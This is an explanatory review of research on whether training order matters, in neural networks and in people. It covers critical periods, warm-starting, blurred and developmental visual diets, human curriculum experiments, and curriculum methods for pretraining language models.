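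Another explanation is competition between sources of information. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) found critical periods even in deep linear networks, whose units only multiply and add, but not in shallow ones. Suppose a network receives two noisy copies of a signal, one through each "eye", and adds up the two paths. If one eye is closed at first, the other path learns most of the task alone. When the closed eye opens, using both copies would still be better, so its path gets an error signal. In a one-layer network, the path has one weight, and the error signal changes it directly. In a two-layer network, the path's strength is the product of two weights, and each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. If both weights are 0.01, the path at first grows 5,000 times more slowly than in the one-layer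 network. It eventually recovers in this example, so the damage is permanent only if training stops first. According to *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), the effect depends on the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

### Starting with half the data

Early training can do lasting harm even when the early data is good. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of an image collection until they had fitted it, and then on the whole collection. These warm-started networks fitted the training images perfectly, as did networks trained on everything from the start, but they did worse on new images. With a ResNet-18 and Adam, warm-starting lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-100. A few epochs on the first half were enough to do damage. Warm-starting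 made almost no difference on an easier set of house-number images (93.6% against 93.5%), and it did not significantly harm logistic regression, which has a bowl-shaped loss.

This matters for curricula because any curriculum with a growing pool of examples is a warm start. It may partly explain why Kommalage and colleagues' staged networks did worse than shuffled ones. However, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found that a growing pool of random images did no harm, so the damage probably depends on the training recipe. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), and their best CIFAR-10 network was far below the roughly 95% accuracy that a ResNet-18 can reach. When they tried other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks did catch up. But these took about as long to train as networks trained from scratch, and they recovered by forgetting,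 as their final weights bore little relation to those they had after the first half.

Ash and Adams traced the problem to an imbalance, since images the network has not seen produce much larger gradients than familiar ones. Their remedy, applied between the two phases, shrinks every weight and adds a little noise:

w ← λ · w + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

Suppose a network gives a cat picture a score of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", which works out to a 98% probability of "cat". Halving the last layer's weights halves the scores and lowers that probability to 88%. The network's answer is the same, but the error signal from this familiar picture grows from 0.018 to 0.119, so old and new images influence the weight updates more equally. Shrinking the weights closed the gap in accuracy and kept some of the time saved.

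Over long training on changing data, a network can completely lose its plasticity, which is its ability to adapt to new data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a finding that standard networks lose plasticity within a few million steps. It lists three possible mechanisms: units can die, meaning that they output zero for every input and so receive no gradient; weights can grow too large; and the network's activity can collapse into a few directions. These don't always occur together, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown.

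### Starting with poor eyesight

Newborn babies see very blurred images, and their sight takes years to sharpen. Children born blind and treated late start with sharper vision than a newborn's, and often have trouble recognising faces afterwards. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018), Vogelsang and colleagues proposed that the blurred phase is useful because it makes the visual system combine information over larger areas. They trained networks to recognise faces. Networks trained on blurred images and then sharp ones could recognise faces at many levels of blur. Those trained only on sharp images recognised only sharp faces, and those trained on sharp images and then blurred ones recognised only blurred faces.

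Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, argued that the reported benefit of training on blurred images first mainly shows that a network tested at several resolutions does better if it was trained at several. Using the same network and data but a different method, they found no advantage in starting with blurred images.

In object recognition, later training seems to undo most of the effect of early training on blurred images. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained networks on 16 kinds of object, with eight random starts per condition. Networks that saw blurred and sharp images mixed throughout recognised blurred objects about as well as people did. Networks that went from blurred to sharp images over 60 epochs were hardly better than those that saw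 only sharp images, and changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't help. The last 20 epochs contained no blur, which was evidently long enough for the networks to lose most of what they had learned from the blurred images.

### A developmental visual diet

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated more of human development in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and fitted curves for sharpness, colour vision and contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. Each training image passes through filters set to the network's current "age". The contrast filter breaks the image into waves of different widths and deletes the weak ones. In the main version, the threshold for deletion starts at about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's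 power and falls as the network ages.

Their main test used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Adults score about 0.96. A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million photographs scored 0.34 and was 63.0% accurate on ordinary photographs. With a mild version of the diet, it scored 0.70 and its accuracy rose to 65.0%. A balanced version scored 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest version scored 0.90. Lu and colleagues picked these versions from 48 settings tried on a smaller collection, but the settings also worked on two larger ones without further tuning.

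The balanced network was also more robust than the normal one. It was about twice as accurate under severe noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with faults such as missing pixels. Under an adversarial attack, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 11% for the normal network. But the strongest version of this attack changed each pixel by at most a thousandth of the brightness range, about a quarter of one step in an ordinary image file. Larger attacks could easily remove the advantage.

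Blur accounted for little of the shape bias. In one set of tests, the score was 0.85 with the full diet, 0.73 with contrast development alone, and 0.41 with blur alone. Yoshihara and colleagues also found small effects from blur.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks on the same range of filters with the ages shuffled. Averaged over three random starts, the networks trained in the natural age order kept a higher shape bias throughout the later part of training. This is good evidence that order matters, because the shuffled networks had the advantage of training on immature images late, with less time to forget them. However, Lu and colleagues reported this control only for shape bias, not for corrupted images or attacks.

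### Degraded images in order and in a mixture

Two later studies with similar controls disagree about how much training order adds. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj and Gandhi, 2025) responds to Achille and colleagues. Its networks trained on blurred CIFAR-10 images for the first 40 of 200 epochs, with a weaker blur after epoch 13. After epoch 40, most images were sharp, but a fifth were still blurred, a practice called replay.

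| Training | Errors on clean images | Errors on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Blurred to sharp, with replay | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| A fifth of images blurred throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| 20 blurred epochs, then sharp only | 20.21% | 23.52% |

The corruptions included noise, snow and fog. Nearly all the gain came from including blurred images in the mixture. The ordered version beat the plain mixture by 0.44 points on corrupted images, but the same method has an error of 18.78% elsewhere in the paper, so that lead is smaller than the variation between the paper's results.

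Raj and Gandhi attribute the errors in the last row to forgetting, but forgetting blurred images should not make a network worse at clean ones. The result looks more like the lasting damage that Achille and colleagues described, although a fourfold rise in errors after only 20 blurred epochs needs to be replicated.

Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, found a larger effect of order. Their networks learned without labels from videos, some filmed by a camera on a child's head. For the first 30% of training, the images went in stages from greyish to coloured and from blurred to sharp. The remaining 70% used standard images. A control network saw the same degraded images in random order, then had the same second part. The ordered version scored higher on object recognition in the child's videos with all four combinations of network and training method,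 by between 2.7 and 16.4 points. It also scored higher on corrupted versions of those videos in every case. The effect of the early order therefore lasted through more than twice as much identical training.

The size of the effect is less certain. Cai and colleagues chose the 30% split by searching for the one that worked best for their method. In the case with the 16.4-point gap, the shuffled control also scored 9 points below ordinary training, so the random mixture may have disrupted training and been a poor measure of what the network could do without an order.

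### Why early blur harms some networks and helps others

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Achille and colleagues tested on sharp images, where Raj and Gandhi's blurred-first network also did worse than a normally trained one. It did better only on corrupted images. As Raj and Gandhi extended the blurred phase from 5% to 40% of training, errors on corrupted images fell from 19% to 17.3%, while errors on clean ones rose to 9.02%. Lu and colleagues' mild diet, which raised accuracy on ordinary photographs, aged the network by four months per epoch, so it would reach age 25 after 75 of its 300 epochs.

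The lasting effect also depends on what information is missing from the early images. Upside-down pictures still contain edges and textures, so the lower layers can learn features that remain useful. Shrinking a picture to 8 by 8 pixels leaves a sixteenth of the original values, so the network gets no training on the detail that was removed.

The network must also still be able to change when better data arrive. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained simple image classifiers first on real pictures with random labels, and then mainly on the correct task. Small networks ended up much less accurate than ones that had trained on the correct task first, while very wide networks lost little accuracy. The small networks were large enough to learn the task, but they reused more of the units that had been most active in the first phase. Swapped class names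 did no lasting harm in the experiments by Achille and colleagues, probably because all cats still share a label after the swap, whereas random labels force the network to memorise each picture.

Harwani and Zheng found a similar pattern in language models with up to a billion weights. Models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second half were worse at English than models trained on English in both halves. But the latter also saw about twice as much English. Comparing the first group with a model trained only on the second half would show whether the first half did harm or merely failed to help. Their remedy was to use English text from the later phase for 30% of the updates throughout training. This improved the models' English, but the models also saw more English, so this comparison has the same problem.

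Gradual change seems safer than a sudden switch. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that loss of plasticity is less severe when the data change gradually, and that blending one task into the next can reduce it. This may be one reason a slowly maturing visual diet does less harm than a cataract that disappears suddenly.

Early experience can also leave traces that don't show in behaviour. People adopted abroad as children often seem to lose their first language completely, yet careful tests find remnants of it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) simulates their experience in speech networks, where the experimenters control the learning rate and no brain is maturing, and finds traces of the forgotten language there too. These traces are concentrated in the low-level representations, the same place where early blur causes lasting damage.

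## Why do people often learn better from simple to complex?

People often learn better from simple to complex because later lessons build on earlier ones, and because several difficult cases in a row can make learners abandon a simple habit that is usually right. Schools rely mainly on the first reason. The evidence for the second is newer and comes from experiments that give people and small neural networks the same training. Training order affects people and networks similarly on some tasks and in opposite ways on others, so a curriculum that helps a person may not help a network.

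### A rule with two exceptions

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to sort eight pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, so someone who looked only at that feature would score 75%.

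Each person made 240 choices in five blocks of 48, with feedback after every choice. In the shuffled condition, a quarter of the trials in each block showed exceptions. In the simple-to-complex condition, that share rose from zero in the first block to half in the last, and in the complex-to-simple condition it fell from half to zero. Each bug appeared the same number of times in all three orders, so the experiment isolates order better than most of the machine-learning experiments. Everyone then sorted each bug twice more without feedback.

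People showed a simplicity bias, as networks do. In the first shuffled block, they got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because many applied the rule to bugs that didn't follow it. By the third block, 48% used the rule alone and 25% used the rule with its exceptions.

Rubruck and colleagues also trained one network for each person, on the exact sequence of bugs that person had seen. Each network had 32 hidden units, small starting weights and random noise in its activity. The table gives the share of learners who used the rule with its exceptions in the final test.

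| Order | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Shuffled | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The match is partly by design, since the researchers chose the learning rate and noise that best reproduced people's accuracy and assumed a 30% lapse rate. But the curriculum beat shuffling on exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings they tried.

Recent practice could also explain the advantage, because the simple-to-complex learners had just finished a block full of exceptions. To test this, the researchers retrained the networks with one more ordinary block at the end. The advantage on exceptions fell from 6.3 to 4.0 points. They did not run this test on people.

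### Why the simple rule is hard to drop

Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit by compression, meaning that a network squeezes its activity into fewer directions as it learns the simple rule. They measured this with the participation ratio, which is usually defined as

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and 3 if it is spread equally over three directions.

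After the first block, the networks had arranged all eight bugs almost entirely along a line from "good" to "bad", which put the exceptions at the wrong ends. The features a network has learned to ignore produce almost no activity, so they get almost no gradient, and the network struggles to start using them again. The closed "eye" in the experiments on critical periods had a similar problem.

The rule becomes less reliable as the share of exceptions grows. In the last block of the curriculum, the wings alone give the right answer only half the time, compared with three-quarters of the time in a shuffled block. By the end of training, the curriculum networks separated the two exceptions more than the shuffled networks did, while the separation along the rule's line was about the same. Their participation ratio was only slightly higher (2.37 against 2.27), but across all the networks a higher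 ratio was associated with better accuracy on exceptions.

On this account, the simple phase may contribute very little by itself. It initially made the networks' bias worse, with accuracy on exceptions falling to about 22%, and the benefit came when training included many exceptions. Training networks on the ordinary mixture first and adding extra exceptions later would show whether the simple phase is needed.

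### Unlearning or laying foundations?

If a curriculum works by undoing a simple habit, it should help most when the habit is strong. Rubruck and colleagues tested this on 1,027 new people, and on networks, by first training them on a different set of bugs. Half learned a rule about one feature, and the other half learned an exclusive-or rule, which requires attention to two. Everyone then learned the rule with two exceptions, with the examples either shuffled or ordered from simple to complex.

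The results matched the prediction. After the one-feature rule, the networks' participation ratio was 1.09, and the curriculum later raised their accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points. After the exclusive-or rule, the ratio was 2.93 and the gain was 1.8 points. Among people, the share who had worked out the exceptions by the last training block rose with the curriculum from 42% to 79% after the one-feature rule, and from 51% to 73% after the exclusive-or rule. The difference also appeared in the final test but was smaller.

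Reaction times also supported this explanation. People respond more slowly when a feature they are watching changes, so the researchers could estimate how narrowly each person focused on the one useful feature during the first task. Those who focused most narrowly benefited most from the curriculum.

As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with networks whose hidden layer could not change, so that only the output weights learned. The first task no longer affected the gain, which supports the idea that compression causes the difference between the two groups. But the curriculum still raised accuracy on exceptions by about 11 points, more than in the ordinary networks. Networks with a fixed hidden layer can't expand a compressed representation, so expansion can't be the only way a curriculum helps.

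The usual explanation is that simple lessons teach things that later lessons build on, and some experiments fit this better than others. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023), people had to discover a rule that multiplies a number belonging to one object by the number of stripes on another, then subtracts the number of spots. People who saw the multiplication before the full rule matched the true rule on 44.7% of new cases, compared with 22.6% for those taught in the opposite order. The multiplication is part of the full rule, so learners could build on it without having to discard it.

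If early lessons mainly lay foundations, beginners should gain at least as much from a curriculum as anyone, but if a curriculum mainly undoes habits, more experienced people should gain more. Rubruck and colleagues cite a study in which delaying the exceptions helped adults but not children. That fits their account, in which a curriculum undoes habits, although children and adults differ in many other ways.

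### One rule at a time

Order can also help people when neither part of the material is easier. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked about 200 people to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. How well a tree grew depended on its leafiness in one garden and on its number of branches in the other. Nobody told the participants these rules. Some practised one garden for 200 trials and then the other for 200, while others switched between gardens at random.

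People who had learned one garden at a time did better on the final test, although they had switched gardens only once in practice. The test used new trees and switched gardens at random, which should have favoured people who had practised switching. After mixed practice, people were more likely to merge the two rules into one, such as "plant any tree that is leafy and branchy enough overall". If all kinds of tree are equally common, that rule is right about three times in four, much like the wings in the bug task. When the researchers changed the rules so that each depended on a blend of leaves and branches, learning one garden at a time no longer led to higher accuracy.

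A standard image network, unlike people, learned better from mixed practice, which quickly brought it to almost perfect accuracy on both gardens. When it trained on one garden at a time, its accuracy on the old garden fell to chance after each switch because the new training overwrote the old. First learning to reconstruct unlabeled pictures of trees reduced this forgetting but didn't eliminate it. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* (2024) describes a similar conflict in predicting what happens next in stories, where simple models predict that blocked practice will cause interference but people benefit from it.

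Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, studied whether training order helps people combine what they have learned. Participants used a coloured shape to work out where on the screen to move a pirate. In one version, colour set either the horizontal or the vertical position, and shape set the other. Participants practised nine of the 25 combinations and were then tested on the other 16.

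After practising one feature at a time, 47 of 58 people could place new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 who practised the same nine combinations in random order. Standard neural networks learned the practised combinations too, but only one of 58 generalised after practising one feature at a time, and none of 60 did after random order. The figures for people include only those who passed the training, as the researchers excluded the 127 of 605 participants across the study who failed it.

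Blocked practice probably helps because it changes one thing at a time. If a blue crab follows a red crab and the target moves sideways, colour must control the sideways position. If a blue star follows instead, both features change and both coordinates may move, so it is much harder to tell which feature controls which coordinate. The random walk helped networks learn parities for a similar reason.

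Dekker and colleagues built this idea into a network by adding gates that open only between inputs and outputs that change together. The gated networks generalised about as often as people did, with 47 of 58 succeeding after blocked practice and 45 of 60 after practice in random order. That gap is too small to count as a difference, but a finer measure of the networks' accuracy favoured blocked practice.

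### Where people, animals and networks agree

Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum learning in humans and neural networks*, tested an easy-to-hard order directly. People watched moving dots and pressed one key if the dots were yellow and moving up or blue and moving down, and another if they were yellow and moving down or blue and moving up. The task was harder when more of the dots moved at random. Each of 200 people did 100 practice trials and then 16 hard test trials. Neural networks with four hidden units learned a mathematical version of the same problem.

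| Practice | People above 65% in the test | Networks above 65% in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 60% | 11.5% |
| Same difficulties, random order | 40% | 1.1% |
| All hard | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly half the pairings, then mostly the other half | 16% | 0% |

The last order hurt both people and networks, unlike blocked practice with the gardens. Each garden had its own complete rule, but here half the pairings suggest a rule that is wrong for the other half, as in Elman's exclusive-or example.

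The researchers kept training the networks on hard trials. After a thousand times as much further training, those that had started with all-hard or random practice caught up with the easy-to-hard ones. The easy start had therefore sped up these networks' learning but not improved their final performance. The networks that began with half the pairings never recovered. The human participants got no extra training, so those who started with hard or random practice might also have caught up if they had continued.

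In *Learning to Learn* (2022), Singh, Li and colleagues taught networks whole classes in different orders, such as cats before cars. The networks saw one class at a time and each image once. The researchers tried all 120 orders of five classes, and some worked much better than others. In a separate test with five families of unfamiliar 3D objects, the orders that worked well for people tended to work well for the networks too. Teaching similar classes far apart in time seemed to help. These networks had to avoid forgetting earlier classes as they learned new ones, which is not a problem for a network that trains on all the classes shuffled together.

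Experiments with mice show that a simple first stage can also do harm. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics* (Bowler, Azhar and colleagues, 2025), a mouse smells the same odour twice, for either two seconds (short) or five seconds (long) each time. It should lick for a reward if the durations differ and do nothing if both are short. Half the trials are short-short, a quarter short-long and a quarter long-short.

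Recurrent networks learned the task reliably if they were first trained on short-long and long-short trials together. Networks first trained on short-long trials alone learned to respond after any long smell, which is right in 75% of trials. Further training hardly changed this, and they did no better than networks with no first stage. Mice that started with only short-long trials got stuck in the same habit. The simplest first stage was therefore the worst, probably because it allowed a shortcut that training on both kinds of trial ruled out.

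The researchers also recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in tracking place and time. In mice with the better first stage, the activity tracked time more similarly across the different kinds of trial, as it did in the well-trained networks. The activity in these mice also varied along fewer directions. In the bug task the better-trained networks used slightly more directions, so the number of directions alone doesn't show whether activity is well organised. The comparison between mice has the same weakness as Elman's comparison of internal activity, because the mice with the poorer first stage also hadn't mastered the task.

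*Nature Neuroscience* published the study in September 2026. In University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026), the study's senior author, Jim Heys, compares the result to learning algebra and trigonometry before calculus. The comparison fits the useful first stage better than the harmful one, although both were simpler than the full task.

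### Why a benefit to people may not carry over

People in these experiments had very little practice, 100 trials in the dot task and 240 in the bug task, while an image network may see each of 50,000 pictures a hundred times. Easy-to-hard order helped image networks most when training was very short, so a gain after 240 trials is weak evidence that the order would help a network that trains until it stops improving.

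People and networks also forget differently. Within a single session, people kept the rule for the first garden through 200 trials on the second, while the network lost it. Over months, people forget what they don't practise, so schools have to plan revision, whereas shuffled training automatically repeats every example in each epoch.

People also choose what to attend to and, unlike neural networks, can get bored or tired. Someone who can't find a pattern may start pressing keys at random. In the first bug experiment, 25% of people in the shuffled condition ended up answering at random, always pressing the same key, or following an irrelevant feature, compared with 12.5% in the simple-to-complex condition. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, part of the benefit of starting simple may come from keeping people looking for the pattern.

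Switching between tasks also seems to make people perform worse. To reproduce this effect, *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2023) had to give a network a "sluggish" task signal, which carries over information from earlier trials. Ordinary networks have no such signal, so this possible reason for practising one task at a time doesn't apply to them.

A person in one of these sessions may be most like a trained language model reading examples in its prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compared this in-context learning, in which the weights stay fixed, with ordinary training. Ordinary training worked better with mixed examples, whether or not there was a simple rule. A small network that had learned to learn from its context did better with blocked examples when there was a simple rule,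 as people do, and existing language models also did better with blocked examples on a version of the pirate task. The small network did better with blocked examples because it had practised on them earlier, so this result doesn't explain why people do. But the findings suggest that lessons from human teaching may apply better to the order of examples in a prompt than to the order of the training data.

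## Does ordering the data help when pretraining language models?

Sorting existing text by difficulty hasn't reliably helped language models. It has helped small models in some tests, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The clearest success used text written in stages for this purpose. Companies do change the data during a training run, but they usually save the best material for last, which is different from starting with the easiest.

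During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A large model typically reads each passage only once, so, as Elgaar and Amiri (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, each passage can influence only one stage of training. Order could therefore matter more than for an image network that sees every picture a hundred times, as Saglietti and colleagues' one-layer model also suggests.

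### As many words as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits teams to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) notes that people need no more than about 100 million words to reach native level in a language. Many teams therefore tried to imitate the order in which a child might learn, sorting the text by sentence length, complexity, variety of vocabulary or source.

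In the first BabyLM contest, the most popular approach was some form of curriculum, used by 13 of the 31 teams. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that most of them got no consistent improvement, although one curriculum model did well. One team, in *CLIMB* (2023), tried restricting the vocabulary early in training, ordering the text, and adding the easier task of predicting a word's class. None of these consistently beat the team's own model without a curriculum, but the team did improve substantially on the organisers' baselines by carefully choosing the network's design and training settings.

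*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a regression on the contest entries in which systems with a curriculum scored 3.6 points lower than those without one, after controlling for the other methods they used. This doesn't show that curricula do harm, because the p-value was 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and teams chose their own methods. But the result makes a sizeable average benefit unlikely at this scale.

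Edman and Fraser (2025) wrote in *Mask and You Shall Receive* that earlier attempts at curriculum learning had shown "only minimal success". Their model learns by filling in hidden words, and their curriculum adjusts which words are hidden during training instead of changing the text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) lists their method as the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track.

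Another 2025 entry, *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method* by Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed, did order the text. They chose examples by surprisal, which measures how improbable each word is under the model, and beat the official baseline on several tasks. But they also tuned the vocabulary size and batch size, and the 2023 CLIMB entry shows that good settings can beat an official baseline without any curriculum.

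The contest's rules may also make curricula less effective, because they allow ten passes through the text, and later shuffled passes could erase the effect of the early ordering.

The 2026 BabyLM contest keeps both word limits and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Teams must also save copies of their models during training (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). Testing these copies can show gains in learning speed that would not appear in a final score.

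### Short sentences first

A curriculum can also change which languages are easy for a model to learn. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) used 96 artificial languages that differ only in word order, such as whether the verb comes before the object. Each language had 80,000 training sentences of three to eight words. In an earlier study, El-Naggar and colleagues had trained models on these sentences in random order. This time they trained new models in six stages, from three-word sentences up to eight-word ones. To limit forgetting, each stage also included a few sentences of every earlier length.

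The table shows average perplexity for languages that put the subject first, then the object, then the verb. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

| Model and order | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, shuffled | 41.8 | 65.2 | 102.3 |
| Transformer, short to long | 50.2 | 63.2 | 95.1 |
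| LSTM, shuffled | 38.7 | 85.9 | 131.9 |
| LSTM, short to long | 44.4 | 95.6 | 113.8 |

The curriculum made the models worse on sentences of the lengths they had trained on and often better on much longer ones. On nine- and ten-word sentences, the transformers did comparably or better with the curriculum, but the LSTMs and the simpler recurrent networks did worse in all six basic word orders. El-Naggar and colleagues describe the results at these lengths as comparable or better, which is true only of the transformers.

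The gains on long sentences may have little to do with starting small. In the last stage, three-quarters of the sentences had eight words, the maximum length, compared with a sixth in the shuffled data. Training continued on that stage until the models stopped improving, so they had a lot of recent practice on the longest sentences. Training on that last mixture from the start would show whether the earlier stages contributed anything.

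The curriculum also changed which word orders were easy. For LSTMs tested on short sentences, a language's perplexity with the curriculum was almost uncorrelated with its perplexity without it (0.04). The correlation was higher between two LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Some word orders are far more common than others among the world's languages, and earlier studies found that language models tend to learn the common ones more easily. One explanation is that languages have drifted towards forms that learners find easy. If so, a curriculum that imitates childhood should strengthen this pattern, but it mostly weakened it. For LSTMs on short sentences, the curriculum moved the correlation between perplexity and how common a word order is from −0.14 (common orders slightly easier) to +0.16 (slightly harder). On the longest sentences, common orders were easier with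 or without the curriculum.

These correlations are weak, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that order matters than it gives about human language. El-Naggar and colleagues add that sentence length may be too crude a stand-in for what children hear. The curriculum also lowered accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, for example from 81% to 74% when transformers had to spot a verb of the wrong type.

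### The same text in four orders

Elgaar and Amiri ran a much larger test. They trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models that share one design, with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens each. The text came from the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They cut it into passages of 2,048 tokens and gave the models the same passages either in random order or sorted by one of three scores: the age at which people typically learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. At one billion weights, they had the resources to test only random order and verb variety.

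The smallest model went through the same phases in the same sequence under all four data orders, but the time it spent in each phase differed. Elgaar and Amiri found this by recording 14 properties of the weights at successive points in training and fitting a statistical model that assigns each point to one of five hidden states. The result fits well with Liu and colleagues' Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, the idea that models acquire skills in a stable order. However, five states give only a coarse description of training and could miss smaller differences in what the networks learned.

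The order did affect how stable training was. Elgaar and Amiri measured the gradient noise scale:

B = tr(Σ) / ‖G‖²

where G is the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients around it. Suppose there is one weight, and two equally likely batches give it gradients of 3 and 1. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so B is 0.25. If the two gradients are 5 and −1, the average is still 2 but the variance is 9, and B rises to 2.25. Models with up to 70 million weights had noisier gradients with shuffled text than with sorted text. In larger models the difference was smaller and less consistent.

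Shuffled text also caused trouble in the output layer, the matrix that turns a model's internal activity into a score for every word. A small model has too few dimensions to represent all the distinctions among words. Late in training, its output layer can come to depend on a few dominant directions. Singular entropy measures this:

H = Σ p_i · log(r · p_i)

where r is the number of directions and p_i is the share of the matrix's total strength that lies in direction i. With four equally strong directions, H is zero. If one direction has 70% of the strength and the others 10% each, H is about 0.45. In shuffled models with up to 160 million weights, H rose sharply towards the end and the loss got worse. The sorted models avoided the jump. At 410 million weights the gap had almost disappeared, and the billion-weight models differed less than the small ones did.

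The order mattered mainly for models that were too small for the amount of text. The four orders gave much the same results at 10 to 60 billion tokens and differed only with longer training. In image networks, by contrast, a curriculum helped most when training was short. This may be because the sorted text protected the small language models from a late failure instead of helping them learn faster. But Elgaar and Amiri kept Pythia's original learning rate and other settings for every order. A lower learning rate or stopping earlier might have protected the shuffled models equally well.

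The sorted models weren't better overall, either. On a test of English grammar, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average, but made no difference for models with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by the age at which people learn words made no consistent difference.

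As a control, one small model trained on the data in reverse verb-variety order. It lost much of the accuracy gained with the original order, so the direction matters. Its output layer still ended up in much better condition than the shuffled model's, so some of the added stability seems to come from sorting in either direction.

Sorting also changed what the text was about. The passages with the lowest scores included a lot of computer code and structured data, so the frequency order began with code and programming questions, moved on to medical abstracts, and ended with ordinary web pages. It also began with rare words, whereas a teacher would begin with common ones. Passages with higher scores did have a higher average loss, so the scores tracked difficulty in one sense, but this is partly because some sources are harder to predict than others. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they can't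 separate difficulty from source. Sorting the passages within each source, while keeping the proportions of the sources constant, would separate them.

Curricula have helped more in shorter runs. *Beyond Random Sampling* tested six measures of difficulty on more than 200 models, trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and found that a curriculum reached the same performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps in the early and middle parts of training. Singh, Band and Adeli (2025) trained on synthetic short stories and then on general web text while adding layers to the network, and beat their baselines on question answering with a model of 100 million weights. Because the network grew while the data got harder, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of data order.

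### Writing the curriculum into the data

*Generative Curriculum Learning* (Maini, 2026) argues that sorting a collection of text can't produce lessons the text doesn't contain. It first confirms that existing methods give inconsistent results. One method raised scores by 6 percentage points on one collection of text and lowered them by the same amount on another. Only uniform sampling, which is equivalent to shuffling, did well on every collection.

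Maini blames the text collections, which nobody designed to progress from basic to advanced material. Web text may contain a page on long division but nothing that prepares a reader for it, and ranking pages by difficulty can't add the missing lesson. The collection may also lack any signal of which material belongs early. In the Pythia experiment, for example, a score meant to capture simple language put computer code first.

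So Maini chose the stages first and generated the data for each one. The method rewrites mathematics problems to suit each school grade from 1 to 7, and the model trains on the grades in order. Models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights trained this way scored 3 to 6 points higher on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (500 harder problems) than models that sampled the same problems uniformly. Maini reports that the advantage extends to code.

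This is the best evidence so far that easy-to-hard order can help in pretraining a language model, because both models trained on the same data. But the gain of 3 to 6 points is probably smaller than it sounds. The score is pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would score 57%, and one with an 11% chance would score 61%. The gain could therefore correspond to an improvement of only a point or two per attempt.

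Part of the gain could also come from training on grade 7 mathematics last. Adding a final phase that mixes all the grades would test this.

*CurLL* provides 23.4 billion tokens of synthetic text for five developmental stages between the ages of 5 and 10, along with a map of which skills depend on which others. Researchers could use this map to test whether a model needs an earlier skill to learn a later one or merely happens to learn it first.

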